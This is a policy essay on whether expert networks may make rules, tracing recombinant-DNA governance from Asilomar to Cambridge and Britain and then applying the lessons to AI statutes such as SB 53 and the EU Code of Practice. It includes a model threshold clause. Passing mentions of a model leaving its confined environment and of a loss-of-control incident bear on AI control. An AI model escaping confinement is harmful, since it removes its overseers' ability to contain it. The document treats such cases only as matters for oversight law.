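Experts may have no right to make rules for other people, even when there is no regulatory capture. Nobody elected the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975, and the public could not have removed them, yet their statement became NIH's interim rules. NIH had the formal authority because it could attach conditions to its grants. It is much less clear why anyone outside the laboratories should have accepted the biologists' decisions.

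### Three grounds for accepting a rule

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons why people accept the decisions of those who govern them. A rule has input legitimacy if people accept it because those affected had a say in making it, and output legitimacy if they accept it because it works. Vivien Schmidt, another political scientist, added a third reason, the quality of the procedure, which she called "throughput". People may put up with a rule they dislike if they could read the draft, raise objections and get a reasoned answer.

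A rule can have one kind of legitimacy without the others. Elected legislators passed Utah's digital signature law, but hardly anyone used it. The IETF's procedure is unusually open, but most people who depend on its standards have never heard of it. ICANN has kept Internet names working, but Froomkin objected that it let officials avoid the procedures that bind federal agencies.

Expert networks mostly claim output legitimacy, the authority that comes from making rules that work. But people learn whether a rule works only after living under it for a while, so experts can offer only a prediction when they write it. In 1975 the public had to rely on predictions from researchers who wanted to resume their experiments. People can also disagree about what counts as working. Containment rules that prevented every accident would not have addressed concerns about which companies would own the results.

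A network that only criticises a proposal needs far less authority than one that writes rules. Matt Blaze needed none to expose the flaw in the Clipper chip. Experts who draft for an elected legislator also have a stronger claim to authority, since the legislature still has to vote, though the vote adds little if members do not understand the text. Authority is hardest to justify when a network writes the rules itself, as the biologists did at Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts that meeting, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty made by states that took effect a month later.

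### A town meeting of experts

Senator Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. "In private" was slightly unfair, since journalists attended the meeting and the organisers had invited their critics, but he was right that hardly anyone there could speak for the public.

The best early critique came from a participant, Roger Dworkin, the lawyer who had alarmed the scientists with talk of liability. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, Dworkin (1978) estimated that scientists outnumbered policy experts by about 35 to one. Policy had a short slot on the first afternoon and one evening session, and at other times the chairs ignored questions about it or ruled them out of order. Harold Green, a law professor who spoke in the afternoon slot, recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that a young molecular biologist he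 met on the way to dinner asked him, "What are you doing here?" after he explained what he did.

Dworkin compared the Asilomar conference to a New England town meeting of the 17th or 18th century, where the leading men made proposals and their neighbours, who had to go on living with them, agreed. The participants shared rooms and meals for three days. On the last morning, with 2,500 words to settle by noon, they proposed amendments so fast that they were hard to write down. When someone asked for more discussion, the organisers pointed to the deadline and said the wording need not be perfect because the statement was not a "legal" document, but NIH soon based its guidelines on it.

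Dworkin objected to the meeting as an institution, not to the organisers' conduct. They had halted their own work, and he doubted that any of them was better off for having raised the alarm. But he argued that scientists who set limits for scientists will always be accused of self-interest, and cannot disprove the accusation even when it is false. The participants also had little training in ethics, economics or law, and little wish to discuss them. Their consensus depended partly on who had stayed away. It made sense for critics to send an open letter instead of attending, because attending and losing the vote would have lent the statement moral weight. For these reasons Dworkin thought it would be a serious mistake to give such a meeting legal power.

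He also thought that Asilomar, though early, came too late. By 1975 the technique existed and had excited everyone who might use it, so nobody at the meeting discussed whether to do the research at all. This is a fair description, but it is hard to see what would have satisfied him, since people cannot assess a technique before someone has thought of it. He wanted an institution that could anticipate problems but did not say how it would work.

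The meeting did not fully represent scientists either. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Meselson would have added a better understanding of that threat. Nobody came from the developing world, though other foreign scientists attended. Their presence mattered because some Europeans had suspected the Americans of using the moratorium to keep a lead in the new technique, according to Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

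### Was the question too narrow?

Forty years later, when biologists were proposing Asilomar as a model for governing the gene-editing method CRISPR, three scholars of science and society made a broader criticism. *CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that scientists at Asilomar had narrowed the question to the risks they knew best, which left everyone else to defer to them. Experts could then treat outsiders who raised other questions as people who had misunderstood the science. But people who oppose a technology often understand it well enough and disagree with its developers about how they want to live.

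Asking how to keep altered bacteria inside a laboratory limits the answers to grades of containment and leaves out both a ban on the work and a rule about who should own the products. The Asilomar organisers kept ethics and deliberate misuse off the agenda. The participants also set aside outdoor releases of altered organisms because they did not think they could assess the risk reliably. When American regulators later approved such releases with little public discussion, activists had to sue to make them obey existing environmental law. Jasanoff and colleagues see the long international fight over genetically modified crops as the public reopening everything that Asilomar had left out.

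That last step is too quick, because nobody in 1975 had a genetically modified crop to discuss, and a four-day meeting that took on farming, patents and food security would probably have agreed on nothing. The criticism is more convincing when applied to the period after the crops arrived, when few people in authority went back to the excluded questions. The three critics recommend a model that the National Research Council proposed in 1996, in which officials return to their original framing of a risk as experience accumulates.

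Hurlbut (2025) went further in *Taking responsibility*, an essay for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, concluding that self-regulation on the Asilomar model may win scientists public acquiescence and autonomy for a while but has produced "reactive distrust" in the long run. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, made a similar case in February 2025, saying that experts had neglected matters such as the consolidation of farming and that people who feel shut out of decisions lose trust in science (Ford School of Public Policy, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy*, 2025).

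This is plausible but hard to test. Fear of the technology did linger. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the Cambridge fire department refused to enter Biogen's building when a fire alarm went off by mistake. But the firemen may have been afraid because scientists had announced a danger, and a more democratic announcement might have frightened them just as much.

### The defence

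Berg, the main organiser, agreed with the critics that Asilomar had considered only a narrow question. He thought the meeting succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about, according to the summary in *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024). He wrote in 2008 that it had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". Jasanoff and her co-authors object to the assumption that geneticists are entitled to push research that far unless somebody proves a physical danger. The safety record cannot settle this disagreement, because it is mostly about who should have to justify themselves.

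Fredrickson defended the scientists on different grounds. He called their agreement a difficult and commendable achievement, and he thought they had risked the freedom their work depended on. They were already used to governing themselves because panels of fellow scientists judged their applications for federal money. LeRoy Walters argued that early candour earned the public's confidence, which is nearly the opposite of Hurlbut's conclusion.

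The output defence draws some support from the safety record. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe by 1982. But if the danger was slight all along, looser rules would also have led to few accidents. The record is therefore better evidence for the biologists' later judgement that the work was safe than for the rules they wrote in 1975.

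By 2000 some of the defenders had doubts. Alexander Capron, another of the lawyers at the 1975 conference, organised a meeting that many of the original organisers attended. According to Blue and Hogan, they agreed that the original model no longer suited the field, because opinion had become polarised and commercial interests had undermined the legitimacy of scientific self-government. The model still remained popular, and in 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only workshop at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. Blue and Hogan criticise these as vague and as a way for industry to keep control. The principles were also voluntary, and no agency was prepared to make them a condition of funding, as NIH had done for the biologists.

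### The Cambridge review board

Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave the decision to people who were not doing the research. Harvard wanted to build a P-3 laboratory there, the second most secure kind, and the city council held two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records Mayor Alfred Vellucci telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that on 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P-3 and P-4 work and set up a review board.

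The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council from the City of Cambridge (1976). He had considered a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the rest. He had also considered a panel of scientists. The dispute, though, had begun among scientists, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without a settled view. So he appointed residents "from different walks of life", with the city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, in the chair. They included:

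- a former mayor who ran a business, and a former city councillor;
- a structural engineer;
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board;
- a member of a neighbourhood committee;
- a public health nurse and social worker;
- a doctor certified in infectious diseases.

Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University also served on the board. Scheffler describes him as aligned with Science for the People, so the board was not quite as neutral as Sullivan wanted. The board was not entirely lay either, because the doctor and the nurse knew something about infection. Fredrickson later regretted leaving that expertise off the NIH committee.

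Sullivan asked the board only whether P-3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for reports and laboratory plans. At least 35 people gave the 75 hours of testimony, and the members deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They behaved like a jury, and in Scheffler's account the scientists had to show "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the work was safe for the city. Nobody could have met that standard literally in 1976, so the members must have applied it with some common sense.

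In January 1977 the board found unanimously that the DNA research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and it added health monitoring for researchers. The city also required safety training and seats for laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees, according to the National Library of Medicine's material on the Hogness letter. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council rejected Vellucci's attempt to ban the research completely, and that Vellucci then joined the unanimous vote for the board's recommendations. The ordinance banned P-4 work. David Baltimore of MIT complained to his provost that it stopped him doing experiments that NIH allowed.

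George Wald, who opposed the research, and Meselson, who disagreed with him about it, both praised the board to The Harvard Crimson. Praise from both sides is better evidence of a fair procedure than praise from the winning side alone. *A Controversy On Tape* quotes the historian Rae Goodell, who later wrote that people largely considered the process democratic and the outcome reasonable.

The board showed that laypeople can work through conflicting technical testimony and reach a sensible answer if they have enough time. It is less clear why their answer came so close to NIH's. The members may have judged the evidence for themselves and found that NIH was roughly right. But they also started from the NIH guidelines, which Sullivan had told them to review, and they put the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside their remit. Jasanoff and her co-authors could therefore make much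 the same complaint about Cambridge as about Asilomar, because the question remained technical even though laypeople now judged it.

Their verdict was harder than NIH's to dismiss as the scientists' own work, because it came from neighbours and the elected council made it law. Companies came to value this. In 1980 Biogen preferred Cambridge partly because the argument there was over, while surrounding towns were unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, planned a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, but residents objected, and it moved to Cambridge in 1982 after a spell in Boston. Scheffler argues that local rules helped the industry grow. They probably did, though Biogen's scientists also wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and the city wanted the tax revenue.

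Lay oversight later lapsed, however. By 1979 the standing committee that enforced the Cambridge rules had lost too many members to function. When Biogen inquired about a site in 1980, it emerged that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. Biogen then helped the city write new ones.

### Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group

Britain instead created a permanent national body, as an official working party had recommended. Shirley Williams, the education secretary, named its first 13 members in December 1976, in a written answer recorded in Hansard (1976), the official report of Parliament. Most were scientists or doctors, and two came from the companies Beechams and ICI. The chairman, Gordon Wolstenholme, directed a scientific foundation. Williams promised to add employee representatives, whom the Trades Union Congress (TUC) nominated, and the group also had members who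 represented the public.

The group advised anyone doing genetic manipulation, reassessed the risks as methods changed, and kept records of secure laboratories and safety officers, but it could not make rules. In 1978 the government adopted regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act that required laboratories to give notice of such work. A minister blamed "extensive consultation" for the delay (Hansard, 1978). The act covered companies as well as universities, closing a gap that Congress had left open. Because the regulations rested on Parliament's authority, they answered Kennedy's complaint better than Asilomar had.

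The group ran into trouble over commercial secrets. In December 1977 it adopted a special procedure for proposals that a company considered especially sensitive. If the chairman agreed, only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a confidentiality declaration would see them. The TUC's nominees abstained from the vote and did not sign. Hansard (1978) reports that one MP asked by what authority the chairman had "banned" them, and Williams replied that most proposals would still go to everyone. Nobody had banned the nominees, but without signing they could not see the sensitive proposals. Laboratory workers would be the first people hurt in an accident, and their representatives could examine the sensitive plans only if they promised not to discuss them with the workers.

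The British group therefore mainly shows what laypeople need in order to judge science, rather than whether they can. Lay members can do little without access to the documents. It is also hard to tell how often the union members changed a decision. According to Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*, the government announced in 1984 that it would abolish the group because experts increasingly agreed that the hazards, "though real", were smaller than people had feared. A new committee under the Health and Safety Commission took over. The 1978 regulations covered only laboratory work, according to Stewart's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering*, so lay membership had not much broadened the range of issues considered in Britain either.

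### Back to Asilomar in 2025

The fiftieth anniversary meeting, in February 2025, was partly an attempt to answer the critics. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, organised it with the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy and the Science History Institute. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that more than 300 people came, over twice as many as in 1975, including regulators, social scientists, artists and 60 younger researchers. Campos opened by acknowledging that some people remember the first conference as an elitist attempt to avoid regulation. The agenda covered the release of engineered organisms into the environment, AI in biology, synthetic cells, the future of biotechnology, and biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had excluded.

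Over the next three months, the participants drafted and endorsed 27 "entreaties" rather than trying to agree on one statement. Each needed the support of at least a tenth of those who had attended. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes several, including one that condemns biological weapons and another that proposes graded levels of access to the data used in biological AI models. The working group on data had discussed Evo 2, a model whose developers left the genomes of human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put them back and posted the result online.

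The meeting answered the complaint about who was in the room, at least compared with 1975, and much of the complaint about what they could discuss. It also avoided Dworkin's noon deadline. But the broader conference produced a much weaker result than the 1975 one. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, an August 2026 post on the Making Science Public blog, explains why. In 1975 the scientists promised to restrict their own work, and NIH could turn that promise into rules. An entreaty asks other people to act and commits its signatories to nothing, so it gives a regulator no promise to turn into rules. Because the threshold was a tenth of participants, an entreaty also need not represent what most of them thought.

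An agency could still put one of the 27 texts through its own public procedure, which would give it more authority than the 1975 statement had. The people affected would have to take part at that point, because they had little role in writing the texts. Kong (2025) writes in *On Trust*, one of the entreaties, that the 300 participants formed "our own collective bubble".

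## How should AI safety statutes be drafted in light of this record?

Legislators drafting AI laws are in much the same position as those who took up recombinant DNA, digital signatures and encryption. Few people understand the technology, most of them have a stake in it, and they disagree about how dangerous it is. The older cases therefore offer warnings, but AI differs in ways that change some of the lessons.

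In 1976 NIH could turn the biologists' promises into rules because most researchers depended on its grants. Frontier developers are rich companies that don't need grants, so only a statute can reliably bind them. They can also spend far more to influence that statute than the universities spent in 1978.

Much of the evidence is also inside the companies. Matt Blaze found the flaw in Clipper by testing a device, and NIH could feed altered bacteria to mice. Outsiders can test a released AI model, but they cannot see how it behaved in training or internal use unless the developer lets them. In their Carnegie report on SB 53, Ziosi et al. accept that companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which an early law may entrench a bad policy and a late one may leave people exposed.

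Utah's legislators faced the same dilemma and acted too early, but they had years to notice their mistake. AI changes within months, and SB 53's definition of a reportable incident proved inadequate seven months after the law took effect. We also can't infer much about AI from the safety record of recombinant DNA, because new evidence was making the laboratory bacteria look safer by 1977, while several risks from AI have gone from hypothetical to documented since 2025.

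AI companies are wealthy and secretive, which favours binding duties and access for outsiders. The technology also changes quickly, which is a reason to keep technical detail out of the statute.

### Techniques and outcomes

Utah's legislators wrote one technique into law, and the technology-neutral law that replaced their act has aged much better. But naming a technique makes compliance easy to check, whereas a company can satisfy a law that names only a goal by doing very little. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk but doesn't prescribe a method, and Bullock reports that xAI complied with a bare-bones document written in general terms.

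A law can also name the wrong outcome, as SB 53 did with loss of control. The condition that left out the Hugging Face hack was probably a concession rather than an oversight by the sponsors. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists 13 ways legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

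The European Union's AI Act specifies what companies must do and leaves the methods to a code of practice that is easier to revise. Companies with the most capable models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

This division suits AI better than either extreme. A statute could require a report whenever a model leaves the environment its developer confined it to, even if no one is hurt, and leave the choice of tests to guidelines. But the agency needs to start with a procedure for revising the guidelines, which NIH did not do.

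### Thresholds

Legislators use training computation as a rough proxy for what a model can do, mainly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Encryption export rules relied on a similar proxy, key length, and officials let the key-length limit go out of date.

A fixed numerical threshold is clear, and nobody can lobby an agency to move it, but it can cover the wrong models. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, reports that Newsom's first expert group made this argument. The group said a fixed threshold could miss a small model that helps design malware and catch a large one that only analyses business data. It wanted regulators to consider capabilities and context as well, which is sensible. However, a developer cannot know how a model will behave under testing until it has trained the model, so a number is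 still useful for deciding who must test.

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a company may contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the European Commission can designate other models individually. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

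The Commission has been slow to use its power to revise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to changing it. The power to revise a threshold achieves little if nothing requires the agency to decide whether to use it.

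### Review dates and expiry

Utah and Washington kept their digital signature acts for years after the technology-neutral laws of 2000. A compulsory review would have made legislators revisit them sooner. SB 53 has a modest version of such a review, which requires the California Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions.

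An expiry date is a stronger measure. The House DNA bill of 1978 would have applied the NIH rules to everyone for two years, which made an imperfect text easier to accept. But opponents of an expiring law only have to block its renewal, and AI companies have plenty of money for that. Start dates can also slip, as when the EU delayed key rules for high-risk AI systems in 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought Brussels more time.

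The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended its preemption of state laws after three years. This may be the best use of an expiration date, because the states would get their authority back if Congress did nothing.

### Preemption

The dispute over preemption helped kill the DNA bills, and the Cambridge ordinance that Harvard wanted to escape later helped attract Biogen to the city. Both are reasons to hesitate before overriding state AI laws, which are the only American statutes on frontier safety in force. If Congress replaced them with a weak law, the mistake would affect the whole country.

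The best argument for a federal law is about capacity. Bullock argues that serious AI regulation may become necessary within ten years, possibly within two, and that only the federal government has the staff and resources to carry it out. An agency cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so he wants Congress to start now. This argument supports creating a federal regulator more than preempting state laws, because the regulator could build expertise while those laws remained in force. Companies still have a fair claim to relief from duplicate reports and audits.

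Congress could address that claim by replacing state rules only on subjects that the federal law regulates, as Bullock proposed. It could also add the 1978 House bill's exception for stricter local rules necessary to protect health or the environment. Companies would then face less uniform rules, and courts would have to decide which local rules were necessary.

California has used preemption too. A late change to SB 53 stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models. A California city could still appoint a review board like the one in Cambridge, but it probably could not turn the board's recommendations on these models into an ordinance.

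### Who pays the evaluators, and who appoints them

The experts the government chose to evaluate Clipper reviewed its algorithm but not the escrow mechanism, where Blaze found the flaw. Whoever appoints evaluators can influence what they examine as well as what they conclude.

Under the Illinois law, AI companies hire and pay their own auditors, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards," though the field has hardly any. Having companies pay is practical because they have the money and know their own systems. Government evaluators would be more independent, but governments have few of them. The unit that evaluates frontier models for the whole EU has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

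Legislators could require developers to pay a fee for evaluation and have the regulator assign each evaluator from a licensed list. The evaluator would choose the tests and publish the results, with redactions for security. Evaluators would need time to learn each company's systems, which could delay releases, and the regulator could show favouritism.

California has adopted or proposed some of the needed provisions. Its 2026 law on AI auditors sets standards for their independence. The recommendations the governor released in November would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would let the state order an emergency shutdown.

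### Disclosure and public members

Historians still cannot say for certain who supplied the preemption clause in the 1978 DNA bill. California discloses more, because its committee analyses list a bill's outside sponsors, but the SB 53 analysis does not identify who asked for each of the 13 changes. The latest amendments appeared in print only late in the week before the hearing, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

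A legislature could require members to name anyone outside government who supplied the text of a bill or amendment, along with that person's main funders. Chambers could do this through their own rules, without a statute. The case against disclosure is that a clause is good or bad whoever wrote it, and that opponents would attack the author instead of the text, as some critics of SB 1047 did. Lobbyists could also pass their wording through a friendly group. Even so, disclosure takes little effort and lets other legislators decide how much to discount the advice. Gillian Hadfield, for example, helped develop the idea of licensed private verifiers and then advised on California's November recommendations, which call for mandatory independent verification. Both roles are public, so readers can take them into account.

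Three of the four advisers on those recommendations were professors: Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The fourth, Jason Goldman, was an early product leader at Google and Twitter and later a White House official. None was there as an ordinary resident. SB 53 reserves places for outsiders on the 14-member consortium that plans the state's public computing cluster, with three for labour and three for groups such as consumer advocates, but those members have no power over safety rules.

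The Cambridge review board showed that laypeople can judge technical evidence, and Britain's advisory group showed that laypeople can do little without access to confidential plans. A statute that adds public members to an expert body should therefore give them the same documents as the experts and a right to publish a dissent. Involving the public this way takes time, as it did in Cambridge, and companies would object to showing trade secrets to more people.

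### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU has tried to make expert drafting an official procedure. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. The act requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to help draw up a code of practice explaining how companies can meet these duties. The European AI Office (2024) allowed nine months for the drafting. The office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, would then decide whether the code was adequate.

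The AI Office invited independent experts to apply and chose the chairs of four working groups from the applicants. One of the chairs was Bengio, who had supported SB 1047. The European Commission (2024) reported almost 430 submissions to the first consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing afterwards. Companies also had separate workshops with the chairs, and the office promised to share the minutes with everyone.

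The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. By the end, the European AI Office had counted more than 1,400 participants, 18 meetings and more than 1,600 responses to the drafts. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

The drafts did not fully satisfy civil society groups or companies. The groups wanted companies to disclose more about their use of copyrighted work, while companies doubted that this was feasible, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign the final text. Companies also had more access to the chairs than other participants did, even though they would have to follow the code.

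The EU procedure was much more open than Asilomar. Many people took part, but it is unclear from the number of comments whose comments changed the text. After the code was finished, the signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply it, which has kept the companies regularly involved.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are binding. Companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the act, while other companies must show compliance another way. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The incentive resembles the one NIH created with its grants, except that here an elected legislature had already voted for the duties.

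For the first year the AI Office could not enforce these duties. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A few days earlier, OpenAI had published an account of how it followed the code, as *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the makers of the most capable models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

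The Hugging Face hack exposed a gap in Europe as well as in California. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the EU AI Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether the AI Office could act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

Companies also needed help to interpret the code. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The drafting procedure looks like a success, but after four months of enforcement it is too early to tell whether the code has made models safer.

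### Redrafting a computing threshold

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An earlier version let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed that power and asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations instead, so only a new statute can change that threshold.

SB 1047, by contrast, would have had a state agency update the definition every year with the approval of a new board. The original definition would have stayed in force until the agency acted, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". Taken alone, those words would let the commission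 pick any number.

A version with a trigger, a public record and limits on the department could read:

1. A frontier model is a foundation model that a developer has trained with more computing power than the threshold. The threshold is 10^26 integer or floating-point operations until the Department of Technology changes it under this section.
2. The department shall open a review within 30 days if (a) it receives credible test results showing that a model below the threshold has a capability that any large developer's published safety framework treats as a potential catastrophic risk, or (b) more than 20 developers have trained models above the threshold.
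3. The department shall publish the evidence, its proposed figure, and the names and main funders of outsiders who supplied data or wording. It shall accept comments for 45 days and answer the main objections in writing. If it withholds details to protect security or trade secrets, it shall describe what it withheld and why.
4. The department shall decide within 180 days of opening the review. It may lower the threshold only on evidence described in 2(a). It may raise the threshold only if it finds that the models this would exempt lack such capabilities.
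5. In any 12 months the department may not more than triple the threshold or cut it by more than two-thirds. It may never set the threshold below 10^25 or above 10^27, or change any other part of this law.
6. A new threshold takes effect 90 days after the department publishes it. If the department misses its deadline, the old threshold stays in force and any resident may ask a court to order a decision.

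The lower limit is the EU's current figure. The first trigger uses the frameworks that SB 53 already requires. Any large developer's framework counts, so a company could not avoid a review just by writing a lenient one. The right to go to court is meant to prevent the kind of delay seen in Brussels.

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 the department receives tests showing that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations can give expert help with a biological weapon. Under SB 53, the department's next recommendations would be due by 1 January 2028, and a bill passed that year would normally take effect on 1 January 2029. Under the redraft, the review, decision and notice period would take at most 300 days, so by late November 2027 the threshold could be about 3.3 × 10^25, low enough to cover the model. Ten months is still slow for AI, so a state would need a separate emergency power for an immediate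 danger.

The redraft would make the law less predictable. At present, a company planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows that SB 53 will not apply unless legislators change it. Under the redraft, the law could cover that model within a year, and the company would have to plan for this before training. The public would lose some certainty as well, because a department under pressure from industry could raise the threshold to 3 × 10^26 and exempt models that the law now covers. Each finding would also give somebody grounds to sue, which could delay the change.

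The limits in paragraph 5 keep this uncertainty within a factor of ten in either direction. The effect on small companies would be milder than it sounds, because SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues. A smaller company above a lowered threshold would mainly have to publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents.
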